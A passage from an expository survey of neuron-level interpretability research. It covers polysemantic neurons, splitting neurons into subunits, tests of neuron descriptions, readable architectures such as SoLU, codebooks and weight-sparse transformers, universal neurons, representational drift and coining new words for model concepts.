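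One neuron in the paper has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for "Tornado". The pair has at least two possible explanations. The neuron might have spread from one word to the other through spelling, since both end in "ado", much as the "iy" neuron did. Or it might have spread through weather, since eastern Colorado has many tornadoes. If spelling is the link, the neuron would also activate on words like "desperado" and "bravado", whereas a weather link would make it activate on text about storm shelters in Kansas. The two modes would be related either way, but a reader should take the neuron's activity as a sign of spelling in the first case and of the Great Plains in the second.

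Rare modes are easy to miss. If "Tornado" accounted for 1% of the neuron's strong activations, a random sample of 50 would miss it 61% of the time, and researchers would count the neuron as having one job. With 300 examples, the chance of missing it drops to 5%. The measured share of neurons with one mode therefore depends on how many examples researchers trace for each neuron, and it can only fall as they trace more.

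A clustering method can find a few tidy groups even in data that has no real groups, so Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines. If neurons are the natural units, a random direction, which mixes many neurons, should have more modes or less distinct ones. This is a fairer control than the one in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study of BERT, whose neurons had no special status.

### Splitting a neuron into subunits

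Researchers who find several uses in one neuron can also split it. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, May 2026) does this for image models. It too sorts a neuron's uses by what drives the neuron, assuming that different concepts reach it through different units in the previous layer.

Their method collects the image regions that activate a neuron most. For each region, it multiplies the activation of every unit in the previous layer by the weight that connects it to the neuron. It rescales the resulting list of contributions to length 1, so that only their pattern matters, not their strength. An algorithm then groups similar lists and determines the number of groups from the data. Each group becomes a subunit, and each connection goes to the subunit it clearly contributes to. If a connection contributes about equally to all the subunits, they share its weight.

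Suppose a neuron receives input from three units with weights (2, 4, 2). The first unit detects dogs, the second detects violins, and the third is active for both. The dog subunit gets the weights (2, 0, 1) and the violin subunit gets (0, 4, 1).

| Image | Activations of the three units | Dog subunit | Violin subunit | Original neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (4, 0, 1) | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Violin | (0, 2, 1) | 1 | 9 | 10 |
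| Dog and violin | (4, 2, 1) | 9 | 9 | 18 |

The original neuron has the same activation for a dog and a violin, while the subunits distinguish them. The subunits add up exactly to the original neuron because their weights add up to its weights. This is an advantage over sparse autoencoders, which only approximate the activations they replace. Bağcı and colleagues report that their subunits are about as coherent as those of the best existing methods, or more so. They also used single subunits to steer LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images.

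But the split only helps the reader and doesn't change what the network computes. The next layer still receives only the sum, which is 10 in both of the first two rows, so the information that distinguishes dogs from violins must come from other neurons. The method can also go wrong if its assumption is false. A concept that reaches the neuron by two routes, such as a dog seen from the front and from the side, might be split into two subunits. And because the method starts from the strongest activations, it would miss a use that is both rare and weak.

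Bağcı and colleagues give each of a neuron's meanings its own dictionary entry, as dictionaries do for the two words spelled "bank", while Tigges and colleagues give the neuron one entry with numbered senses. The same clusters could support either layout. A single entry makes more sense if the neuron's uses are related, as Cammarata thinks they usually are, because the entry should then also explain how they are related.

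### Four tests of a description

AI agents that plan and run their own experiments wrote the descriptions for Goodfire's paper. The researchers then tested whether another model could predict a neuron's behaviour from its description, as the GPT-2 XL project had done in 2023.

In the detection test, a judge model read a passage and said whether the neuron would be active. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes the test easier because it seldom exposes a description that is too broad, as the GPT-2 XL scores showed. Even at 95% accuracy, most of the passages the judge flags can be false alarms if the neuron is seldom active. For example, if the neuron is active in one passage in a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of active passages and 5% of inactive ones, about 50 of every 51 passages it flags will be false alarms.

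Mode classification is the task of deciding which of a neuron's modes a passage belongs to. It is the test most like looking up a word such as "bank" in a dictionary, where the hard part is choosing the right sense. A news report about a tornado near Denver would be a hard case for the Colorado neuron.

Simulation is more demanding, because the judge has to give an activation for every token. The researchers scored the simulated values much as for the ablation score, by how much of the damage from switching the neuron off they repair, but only for strong activations. The simulated values repaired 73% of the damage that perfect values in that range would have repaired. For example, if switching a neuron off does 100 units of damage and perfect values in the strong range would repair 80, a simulation that repairs 58 scores about 73%, although 42 units of damage remain.

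In input synthesis, a model used the description to write text meant to activate the neuron, and this text produced stronger activations than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Baeumel and colleagues had also optimised inputs that activated BERT's neurons more strongly than any real word, but those inputs were blends of word pieces that no reader could interpret. Such strong activation from written text shows that the description names something that drives the neuron, but not that nothing else does. For example, text written from the description "Colorado" might activate a neuron more strongly than anything in the collection even if the neuron also responds to tornadoes.

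Tigges and colleagues summarise these results by saying that the more strongly a neuron activates, the more the model depends on it and the more precisely they can describe it. They accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

### How researchers reacted

Some people at OpenAI were delighted with the October essay. Dean Ball said the day it came out was possibly one of the most important in the history of deep learning, and an employee who posts as roon expected people to remember it as a major moment in science. In his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, Ball wrote more cautiously that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about the finding but wrong about what it means. Evžen Wybitul, whom thezvi quotes, noticed that the excitement came mostly from OpenAI staff who don't work on interpretability, while those who do, including Leo Gao, thought the essay was fine.

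Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He objected to the loose definition of a single meaning and said that several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him. The dispute is hard to settle because researchers use "monosemantic" to mean different things. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* separates five criteria and argues that a unit can pass one and fail another. The "iy" neuron is an example of such a unit.

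| Criterion | Does the "iy" neuron meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is active on a coherent set of inputs | Doubtful, since "do it yourself" doesn't look like "iy" |
| It reliably detects one concept | No, if unrelated words that contain "iy" also activate it |
| A short description fits it | Yes, if a list of three items counts |
| It has one causal role | Only if later neurons use all three cases alike |
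| Nobody can split it into smaller parts | No, if different neurons drive it for the letters and for the phrase |

Cammarata replies that little in interpretability depends on the label, but a reader who looks up a neuron still needs to know which of its meanings is present. Goodfire's own technical paper is closer to Nanda's position, because it replaces "one main job" with a small number of modes and counts them.

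Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, about neurons that are dangerous only in combination, like the ones for pointed objects and socks. Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each answer limits the possible answers around it. He expects larger models to have narrower, more recognisable neurons, so explaining an entire network may be easier than finding one vague concept in it, such as deception. He adds, as a highly speculative idea, that this might be most of what people need.

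The crossword argument works well for wrong descriptions, because a mistake about one neuron should clash with what its neighbours do. It works less well for Nanda's example, where both descriptions are right and the danger comes from the combination. A million poles make about 500 billion pairs, too many to check one by one, so researchers would have to trace which combinations the network uses. Methods for finding subcircuits are a start on that.

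Others were more dismissive. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be true, because naming a neuron's job doesn't explain how the model combines that neuron with others. Even for subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues had to keep about 100,000 connections between neurons to preserve most of the behaviour.

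Goodfire also has money at stake, because it sells interpretability tools and benefits if people believe that networks are readable. SVDaily's *AI Research Lab Goodfire Scores $125 Million* (2026) reports that the company raised $150 million in February at a valuation of $1.25 billion. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI has discussed buying Goodfire or forming a partnership with it, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. These interests make outside checks of the audit more valuable, though they are not evidence that it is wrong.

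*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites recursive generalization as a motivation for studying neurons and their circuits directly. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% claim. For the result to be comparable with Cammarata's figure, the study would have to cover weak activations as well as strong ones, and inneratom-ai would have to specify in advance whether "iy" and "do it yourself" count as one job or two.

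## Networks trained to have readable units

Qwen3-32B's neurons formed as the network learned to predict text, and nothing in its design rewarded readable ones. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Softmax Linear Units* that people who try to reverse-engineer networks can also choose how to build them. Their first attempt at a more readable design, made at Anthropic, changed only the nonlinear function of the MLP layers.

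### Neurons that suppress one another

In most MLP layers, a neuron's activation doesn't depend on its neighbours. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes it depend on the rest of the layer:

SoLU(xᵢ) = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + … + e^(xₙ))

Here xᵢ is the weighted sum of neuron i's inputs, and n is the number of neurons. The fraction divides a total of 1 among the neurons, so a neuron with a large sum gets a large share and little is left for the others. With sums of (4, 1, 4, 1), the activations are about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02).

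SoLU shrinks a feature less if it has a neuron to itself than if it is spread across several. For example, the input vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. SoLU turns the first into about (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71% of the length, and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which keeps 25%.

On its own, SoLU made a model perform like an ordinary model 30–50% smaller. The researchers recovered most of the lost performance by adding layer normalisation, which subtracts the layer's average activation and divides by the spread. They trained models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Each performed as well as an ordinary model within 5% of its size.

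Some of the researchers rated 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart without knowing which was which. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages, and called the neuron readable if one rule covered at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, about 60% of the SoLU neurons were readable, compared with about 35% of the ordinary ones. The SoLU neurons included three for the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people.

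In the 64-layer model, the share was 33% without SoLU and 42% with it. Chance could easily produce this difference of five neurons in 60. The researchers suggest that neurons in larger models may represent subtler concepts, which people can't identify in two minutes.

### Features that SoLU may have hidden

The layer normalisation that restored performance may also have undone part of the improvement. Sums of (4, 4, 0, 0) give activations of about (1.96, 1.96, 0, 0), while sums of (1, 1, 0, 0) give only (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0). A person reading the activations would probably ignore the second pattern, but layer normalisation turns both into (1, 1, −1, −1), so later layers receive the same values. A network could use this to pass on features spread across several neurons whenever no neuron is strongly active.

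Elhage and colleagues found signs of this when they compared activations before and after the normalisation. One of them sorted about a thousand examples from a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially when the words described body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text after the normalisation. The researcher doing the sorting knew which examples were which, so the check was informal, but the team thought the effect was too striking to be an accident. They suspect that many features essential to the model's performance have become harder to study.

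They have also lost confidence in their own measure. The ratings covered only strong activations, and SoLU changes which activations are strong, so it can raise the score without removing any mixtures. One rater was also less willing to ignore weak activations, and found about 20% of ordinary neurons readable, compared with about 40% for the other two.

Performance fell when the design discouraged features from sharing neurons and recovered when layer normalisation allowed sharing again. The researchers took this as circumstantial evidence for superposition. But layer normalisation can also help training in other ways, which is why they had originally added it.

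### A layer's state as a few codes from a list

SoLU neurons can still take any value. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, went further and made a network describe its state in a fixed vocabulary. They give a layer a list of vectors, called codes, and apply three steps to its activations:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between the activations and every code.
2. Select the k most similar codes.
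3. Replace the activations with the sum of those codes.

Suppose a layer has two units, the list has four codes and k is 2. If the activations are (4, 1), the similarities are:

| Code | Vector | Cosine similarity | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 0.97 | Yes |
| B | (2, 2) | 0.86 | Yes |
| C | (0, 2) | 0.24 | No |
| D | (−1, 1) | −0.51 | No |

The next part of the network receives A + B, which is (5, 2). Activations of (8, 2) point the same way, so they select the same codes and also become (5, 2). Activations of (1, 4) select B and C and become (2, 4). A code is either on or off and always adds the same vector, so codes pass the test of discreteness by construction.

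The lists usually had 10,000 codes. Choosing eight of them conveys at most 91 bits, whereas 1,024 activations stored at 16 bits each take up 16,384 bits. Tamkin and colleagues inserted the lists into trained transformers and then continued training so that the rest of the network could adapt. Accuracy was much lower when they trained only the codes. The codes therefore describe the retrained network, not the original one.

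Adding codes only slightly reduced the accuracy of a one-layer model trained on children's stories. With eight codes for each attention head, it predicted the next token correctly 57.9% of the time, compared with 59.3% for a model trained further without codes. In a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, codes on the attention heads reduced accuracy from 50.5% to 46.7%, about what a model with 160 million parameters achieves without codes. Putting 100 codes on each MLP layer instead lowered accuracy to 42.5%. Splitting each MLP layer's output into 16 parts, each using 64 codes from its own list, raised it to 48.5%.

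### What the codes meant

The clearest codes came from an artificial task. Tamkin and colleagues invented a system with 100 states, each written as two digits and followed at random by one of ten others. A network had to predict the digits of sequences such as 50-40-59. Each of its MLP layers had only 128 neurons to keep track of 100 states and 686 combinations of a state and the digit after it. Many codes stood for exactly one state, such as a code that was active on the 0 of state 40. When the researchers used such codes to detect states, 97.1% of the detections were correct on average, compared with 70.5% for the best single neuron. Replacing the codes in the MLP layers with those of another state made the network predict almost as if it were in that state.

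Using one code at a time from each list gave this network a clean vocabulary, but only 63.7% of the transitions it generated were valid, compared with 96.8% for the original network. A version that used 128 codes at a time reached 95.8%, but the researchers did their detailed reading on the one-code version.

In the language models, the researchers found codes for months after a preposition, names starting with B, units of area, and fire. Activating the codes for fire raised the share of generated children's stories that mentioned fire from 2.5% to 100%. For dragons, the share rose from 2.5% to 65%. The researchers picked topic codes that looked promising, so these figures don't show how many codes have such effects.

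A code with a good label could still be active on an unexpected token. A code for fighting was active on "the" but not on the "quarrel" next to it, perhaps because the network stores information on neighbouring tokens and collects it later. The researchers found no pattern in some other codes. In the artificial task, several states sometimes shared one code in the later layers, and those states tended to have similar successors. This grouping makes sense for predicting the next state, but a reader can't tell from the code which state the network is in.

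The selection rule picks codes only by how close they are to the activations, which doesn't guarantee that the codes mean anything. A library that numbers its books in order of purchase also has a discrete code, with one number per book, but the numbers don't indicate the books' subjects. Any meaning the codes have comes from training, and researchers have to test for it.

Tamkin and colleagues raise a related worry, that a network could use codes 1 and 2 together for happiness and codes 1 and 3 together for cars. Code 1 would then be discrete but have no meaning of its own. They think the simple selection rule makes such elaborate schemes difficult. They also worry that on/off codes are a poor fit for graded properties such as sentiment, though a network could use different codes for different degrees, as English does with "warm" and "hot".

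A reader would have to look up 3,072 codes for each token, because the 24-layer model has 16 attention heads per layer and uses eight codes per head. The MLP layers in that version have no codes and still consist of ordinary neurons.

### Almost every weight at zero

Another approach is to limit what each unit connects to. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained transformers on Python code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix. They started with almost every weight non-zero and gradually lowered the share they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be non-zero.

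A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few channels, which are the individual numbers in the residual stream. The network has too few connections to spread a concept over many channels. This gives individual channels a special status that they lack in an ordinary transformer, so a single channel can have a meaning, as a neuron can.

The researchers wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing some code. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do the task with all other units fixed at their average activations. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well.

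One circuit decides whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and 9 connections, and works as follows:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the opening mark. One has a positive activation for either kind. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head in a later layer, which copies information from earlier positions in the text, uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark.
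3. The head copies the second neuron's signal to the current position.
4. A positive signal makes the model produce a double mark, and a negative signal makes it produce a single one.

The model still did the task almost perfectly when only the circuit was kept, and removing the circuit severely impaired its performance. One node in the circuit also matched its label across the training text. Its value was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and close to zero elsewhere. Gao and colleagues chose this example for its clarity and say that not all nodes are as clean.

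A second circuit counts how deeply a list is nested, so that the model can close it with one bracket or two. It marks each opening bracket and averages the marks over all the text so far. With invented numbers, two opening brackets in 20 tokens give an average of 0.1 and one gives 0.05, so a threshold between them separates nested lists from flat ones. But two opening brackets in 80 tokens give only 0.025. The researchers predicted from this that the model would close long nested lists wrongly, and it did. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment beforehand. Predicting new mistakes is a harder test of an explanation than accounting for behavior already observed, and a list of the inputs that activate a unit would not have been enough to predict these.

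The channel that holds the average has three meaningful levels: outside a list, in a list, and in a list within a list. It works more like a numeral than an on/off word. When Gao and colleagues forced every unit in their circuits to take only two values, the circuits could still do many of the tasks, though the results were noisy. Allowing more non-zero weights generally made the units easier to convert to two values but also made the circuits larger, so there is a trade-off between discrete units and small circuits.

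Single weights may be readable too. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in these networks can be explained individually, which isn't true of the dense models it tested.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and they lose most of that speed when the non-zero weights are scattered. Gao and colleagues think such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones. Making a network wider without adding non-zero weights improved both its ability and its readability, but they had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each circuit also took a researcher about a day of work, and the three tasks were chosen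 because they looked simple. For harder tasks, concepts were still often spread over several units that also did other things.

### Thirty-five models with known neurons

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, released 35 small language models as a testbed for interpretability methods. These models limit the number of active neurons, not the number of weights. After the usual ReLU, each MLP layer keeps its K largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The 35 models cover seven widths, each with K set to 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. Every model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. The main model has 8,192 neurons per layer, of which at most eight are active at a time.

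GPT-4o-mini described 100 neurons from a network trained to have readable units, then used the descriptions to tell passages that activated each neuron from passages that didn't. It was right 86.6% of the time for this network, 60.5% for a dense model that predicted text equally well, and 66.7% for a dense model of the same width. Guessing would give 50%. Goodfire's judge did much better on the ordinary neurons of a far larger model, but agents that ran their own experiments wrote the descriptions it used. The dense models' low scores may be partly due to GPT-4o-mini writing poor descriptions.

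The researchers also traced why the model gives "eat" a probability of 0.98 after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". With only 11 of the model's 40,960 MLP neurons switched on, the probability was still 95% of that (a faithfulness of 0.95). With only those 11 switched off, it fell to about a fifth. Some of the 11 respond to words in the prompt, others to a hungry character, and the later ones promote "eat". Multiplying the hunger neuron's activation by −5 made "eat" much less likely and "spin" and "wonder" more likely.

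This faithfulness score is less strict than the one Arora and colleagues used, because it doesn't subtract what the model can do with every neuron off. The attention layers stay on throughout and may contribute to the score. The circuit is also specific to one sentence, although 14 of 15 other prompts reached 0.95 within 50 neurons, with a median of 12. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge that a model this small, trained on children's stories, can't have neurons for abstract reasoning or much knowledge of the world.

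Because the neurons are known, the model can be used to test other methods. The output of each MLP layer is a sum of at most eight fixed vectors, which is the structure a sparse autoencoder (SAE) assumes. Yet when an SAE was given the right number of entries and the right number of active ones, the entry closest to each true vector had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 to it. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709. So an SAE can miss a definite vocabulary that exists, and Paulo and Belrose's finding that two SAEs trained on the same layer disagree needn't mean that the layer has no vocabulary of its own.

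### From a readable network to an ordinary one

These models show that a network can predict simple text fairly well with units that people can mostly read. Ordinary networks may still work differently, because two programs can give the same answers by different methods. Gao and colleagues found that their sparse and dense models did poorly on the same tokens, but that shows only that the models behave alike. Their better evidence is that long nested lists also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. A dense model that averages bracket marks should make those errors, but other ways of counting could also fail on long lists.

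The researchers tested the connection more directly by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with bridges at each layer that translated between the two. The training rewarded the pair for still predicting text well when the computation switched from one model to the other partway through. They then took a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to carry the change to the dense model, which became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit for a colon at the end of a line had a weaker effect.

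The bridge turns one readable channel into a change spread over the dense model's activations. This shows that the dense model has a direction for the type of quotation mark, but not whether it has a neuron for it.

Korznikov and colleagues compressed a readable layer into an ordinary one by training a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers of 8,192. Each dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 of the sparse neurons. One dense neuron mixed sparse neurons for body parts that follow "own", verbs that follow "they", words that follow "together" and time expressions that follow "upon".

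The superposition hypothesis predicts this kind of mixture, and here the researchers knew the original parts, as Elhage and colleagues did in their toy model. But the result doesn't settle the dispute with Cammarata, who thinks that ordinary neurons usually grow from one trigger to related ones as a network learns. Instead of learning language, the dense layer learned to copy a finished layer eight times its width, and an ordinary network has no such layer to copy. A closer test would train the dense layer on text from the start and check whether its neurons still mix unrelated members of the sparse vocabulary.

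## Sharing the vocabulary between networks and with people

Gao and colleagues and Korznikov and colleagues found readable units in their sparse networks, but a unit that is readable in one network may have no counterpart in another. Words have to be shared, so if units are words, two networks trained on the same text should have many of the same ones, and people should be able to learn those they have no name for.

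### Neurons that recur

A network's weights start out as random numbers. The easiest place to look for a shared vocabulary is in networks that differ only in those starting numbers. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five such copies of GPT2-medium, which has 98,304 MLP neurons. They ran 100 million tokens through all five and then, for each neuron in the first copy:

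1. They computed the correlation between its activations and those of every neuron in the second copy, and kept the highest.
2. They repeated this for the other three copies and averaged the four results.
3. They did the same after randomly mixing the neurons of each layer, much as Bau and colleagues had rotated AlexNet's axes.
4. They subtracted the average for the mixtures from the average for the neurons.

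If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.75 and its best matches among the mixtures average 0.20, its excess correlation is 0.55. We subtract the 0.20 because two layers that carry similar information will show some correlation whichever axes we choose.

Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they admit is arbitrary. About 1.3% of neurons (1,253) met it. The share was almost the same in Pythia-160M but 4.16% in GPT2-small. The researchers suggest that larger models may have a smaller share of universal neurons, but Pythia-160M is about the same size as GPT2-small, so size can't be the whole explanation.

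They take the low share as further evidence that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does. But the method is strict, because it requires both networks to divide things up in the same way. Suppose one network has a single neuron for four equally common, rare things, and another has a separate neuron for each. The correlation between the broad neuron and any narrow one is about 1/√4, or 0.5, which falls below the cut-off once the baseline is subtracted. Cammarata's finding that smaller image networks had one neuron for many kinds of car, where larger ones had several, would be an example of this. So the 1.3% counts only neurons that respond to nearly the same things in all five networks, and some of the rest may cover the same things but divide them differently.

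### What the shared neurons do

To sort the universal neurons into families, Gurnee and colleagues labelled every token with simple properties, such as "contains a digit", and measured how much of the variance in a neuron's activation each label explained. Suppose a neuron has activations of 4 and 6 on the two tokens with a label and zero on eight others. The variance over all ten tokens is 4.2. The average variance within the two groups, weighted by their size, is 0.2, so the label explains about 95% of the variance.

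| Family | What the neurons respond to | Where they are common |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | One word or part of a word | First two layers |
| Letters | One letter, and more weakly tokens that begin with it (18 of the 26 letters) | Not stated separately |
| Previous token | The token before the current one, for example whether it contains a comma | Layers 4 to 6 |
| Position | How far into the text the token is | Layers 0 to 2 |
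| Syntax | Negation, plurals, verb forms | Throughout |
| Topics | Medical text, or places in Canada, Japan or Latin America | Not stated separately |

The universal neurons are usually inactive and occasionally very active, as we would expect of neurons with one meaning. Most other neurons have a bell-shaped spread of values. The shared vocabulary is smaller than the number of universal neurons, because many of them have near duplicates in the same network. For example, Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the marker at the beginning of a text.

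Some shared neurons are easier to describe by what they do to the output. In the second half of the network, more and more neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as years. In the last layers, neurons that lower such scores outnumber them. The neurons that lower the scores of years are most active when the next token is a year. The researchers suggest that these neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and stop the model from being too confident.

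One neuron in the last layer makes the model's predictions less confident, with almost no direct effect on which token scores highest. It adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that barely affects the token scores directly. The model rescales the whole residual stream before computing those scores, so this addition shrinks everything else in it. If two tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets 88% of the probability they share. If the rescaling halves both logits, the first token still ranks higher, but its share falls to 73%.

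Human languages express uncertainty with words like "perhaps" or a tone of voice. We can state the neuron's job in a sentence, but the neuron has no topic for a reader to find. Its job may also be less simple than that sentence suggests, because in some cases increasing the neuron's activation made the model more certain.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed the universal neurons of five copies of GPT-2 Small through training in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*. The share of neurons that were universal rose from 4.74% a quarter of the way through to 5.71% at three quarters, and more than 80% of the neurons that were universal at one stage were still universal at a later one. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions far more than doing the same to the others. The effect was largest in the first layer, which contains many of GPT-2's neurons for single words.

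That comparison is hard to interpret because it is unclear how many neurons were removed. The results describe removing all the non-universal neurons, about 94% of the total, with minimal effect, which would be very surprising. But the method description calls them "control" neurons, which could mean a smaller sample. If so, the experiment shows only that a universal neuron tends to matter more than a non-universal one.

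### A reading with a margin of error

Comparing neurons between networks, or between stages of training, requires knowing how much a reading would change if somebody repeated it. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) provides this for OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for code with 147,456 MLP neurons. The study covers 169 Python constructs, such as the "for" loop and the function "len".

For each construct, a program generates three sets of prompts:

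- Set A contains the construct doing its job, such as a working "for" loop.
- Set B contains the same token in some other role, such as the word "for" in a comment.
- Set C is ordinary code, the same for every construct.

Everything else in a prompt, such as variable names, varies at the rates found in 253,398 public Python files. Set C gives each neuron's normal spread, which is how much its activation usually varies at a given kind of position. The neuron's entry in the profile is its average activation on set A minus its average on set B, divided by that spread. For example, if a neuron's normal spread is 0.5 and its activation averages 4.5 in loops and 3.5 on "for" in comments, its entry is (4.5 − 3.5) / 0.5 = 2.

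Wilam generates the A and B prompts twice, with different surroundings each time, and calls the two versions twins. The 5% of neurons with the largest entries (7,373 neurons) are the construct's carriers. The carriers found with each twin overlap by about 84%, compared with 28% in an untrained network and 5% for two random sets of the same size. He also runs nine checks, two of which can rule out reading the model at all. One of these shuffles the labels of sets A and B, which should make the profile disappear. In all 31 constructs he could test, the real profile was at least seven times larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

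With a margin of error, partial overlaps can be interpreted. The neurons that carry "for" in a loop and those that carry it in a list comprehension (a compact way of building a list) overlap by only about a quarter, although the token is the same. The neurons for a loop at the start of a line and those for an indented loop overlap by about half, although the two are different tokens to the model. So the neurons partly follow the printed word and partly its grammatical role.

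The profiles don't make neurons into words, and Wilam doesn't claim they do. With a 5% cut-off, the average neuron is a carrier for eight or nine of the 169 constructs. The carrier sets also depend on what counts as normal, and coarser definitions gave sets that overlapped with the originals by only 73% to 87%. He has tested one model on one programming language.

### The same behaviour from different neurons

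In a companion paper, *Representational drift in a code model*, Wilam (2026) read the same constructs at 35 points in the model's main training run. He had predicted that most of the 169 constructs would acquire a settled set of carriers during that run, but none did.

For 16 constructs, the grammar fixes what comes next, so he could also measure how well the model had learned them. For example, Python requires a colon after "for x in y". The model's errors at these positions had mostly stopped falling after the first 4% of training, but its dependence on the current carriers kept growing. He measured this dependence by setting the carriers to zero and comparing the damage with that from zeroing a random set of the same size.

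| Tokens of training | Extra loss from removing the current carriers | Approximate fall in the probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.06 | 6% |
| 84 billion | 0.25 | 22% |
| 2 trillion | 0.40 | 33% |

By the end of training, only 14% of the carriers from the 84-billion-token stage were still carriers. Wilam could not distinguish the damage from removing that old set from the finished model from the damage caused by removing random neurons. However, 57% of departures ended in a return, compared with 17% for similar neurons that had not been carriers. He describes a lasting pool of neurons that can act as carriers, with a changing sample of them doing so at any given time.

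This resembles what neuroscientists call representational drift, in which the cells that carry a memory or skill change over weeks while the animal's behaviour stays the same. Wilam considers five possible causes and thinks the evidence best supports the idea that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training shifts the network between them. He also looked for Cammarata's branching, in which a neuron's meaning spreads to related things. If branching explained the departures, neurons that left one construct's set should have begun responding more to related constructs than to unrelated ones, but they didn't. This is evidence against branching as the cause of the drift, though most branching could happen before the record begins, at 4 billion tokens.

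Nandan and colleagues' 80% would be consistent with these results if a network had a small, stable core of neurons for letters, common words and positions, and used interchangeable neurons for everything else. Nandan and colleagues followed a few per cent of neurons, chosen because other networks have them too, at three widely spaced points, whereas Wilam followed sets of thousands, chosen for their response to one construct. Testing this explanation would require training a second copy of OpenCoder from a different random start.

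Drift does no harm to the dictionary of a finished model, because its weights no longer change, but the dictionary may need redoing after further training. This differs from the problem Paulo and Belrose found, where separate SAE training runs on the same layer of an unchanged network produced different dictionaries.

### New words for the model to learn

If two networks share few neurons, people probably don't have a word for each neuron. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, so people should coin new words (neologisms) for machine concepts and for human concepts they want to teach machines.

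They give several reasons for coining new words. A successful word is general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. It can also be combined with other words, which is hard to do with an entry in a list of features. And a new word makes people less likely to assume they already know what it means. Calling Radford and colleagues' unit the "sentiment neuron" suggests that it tracks what people mean by sentiment, while a made-up name would remind researchers that it may not.

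Hewitt and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that English can already describe anything, if only at length. They agree that a long description may always exist, but point out that nobody could talk easily about houses, courthouses and houseboats without the word "house". The second is that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway. They reply that systems that outperform people must have some concepts that people lack. That is plausible for a game or a scientific problem, but less obviously true for everyday text, which people wrote.

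To show that a model can learn a new word, they worked with Gemma 2B, a small model from Google:

1. They added a new token to the vocabulary, with an embedding copied from the word "Ensure".
2. They put the token into ordinary English prompts, each paired with a preferred answer and a rejected one.
3. They adjusted only the new token's embedding, so that the preferred answers became more likely. All the other weights stayed fixed.

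The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever the new word is absent. Since only the word is new, whatever it comes to mean must be something the network could already do.

The "length" word replaced "ensure" in requests such as "ensure that the response is between 600 and 1,000 words", where the preferred answers met the limit and the rejected ones didn't. On new instructions, plain Gemma never met either of the two limits tested, but it met them much more often with the new word. The writing didn't always improve, and one of the longer answers is a tiramisu recipe that lists ladyfingers as an ingredient but never uses them. Since the prompt still states the number of words, the new word may mean something like "really do this" rather than anything about length. Using it to ask for a rhyming answer would help to show which.

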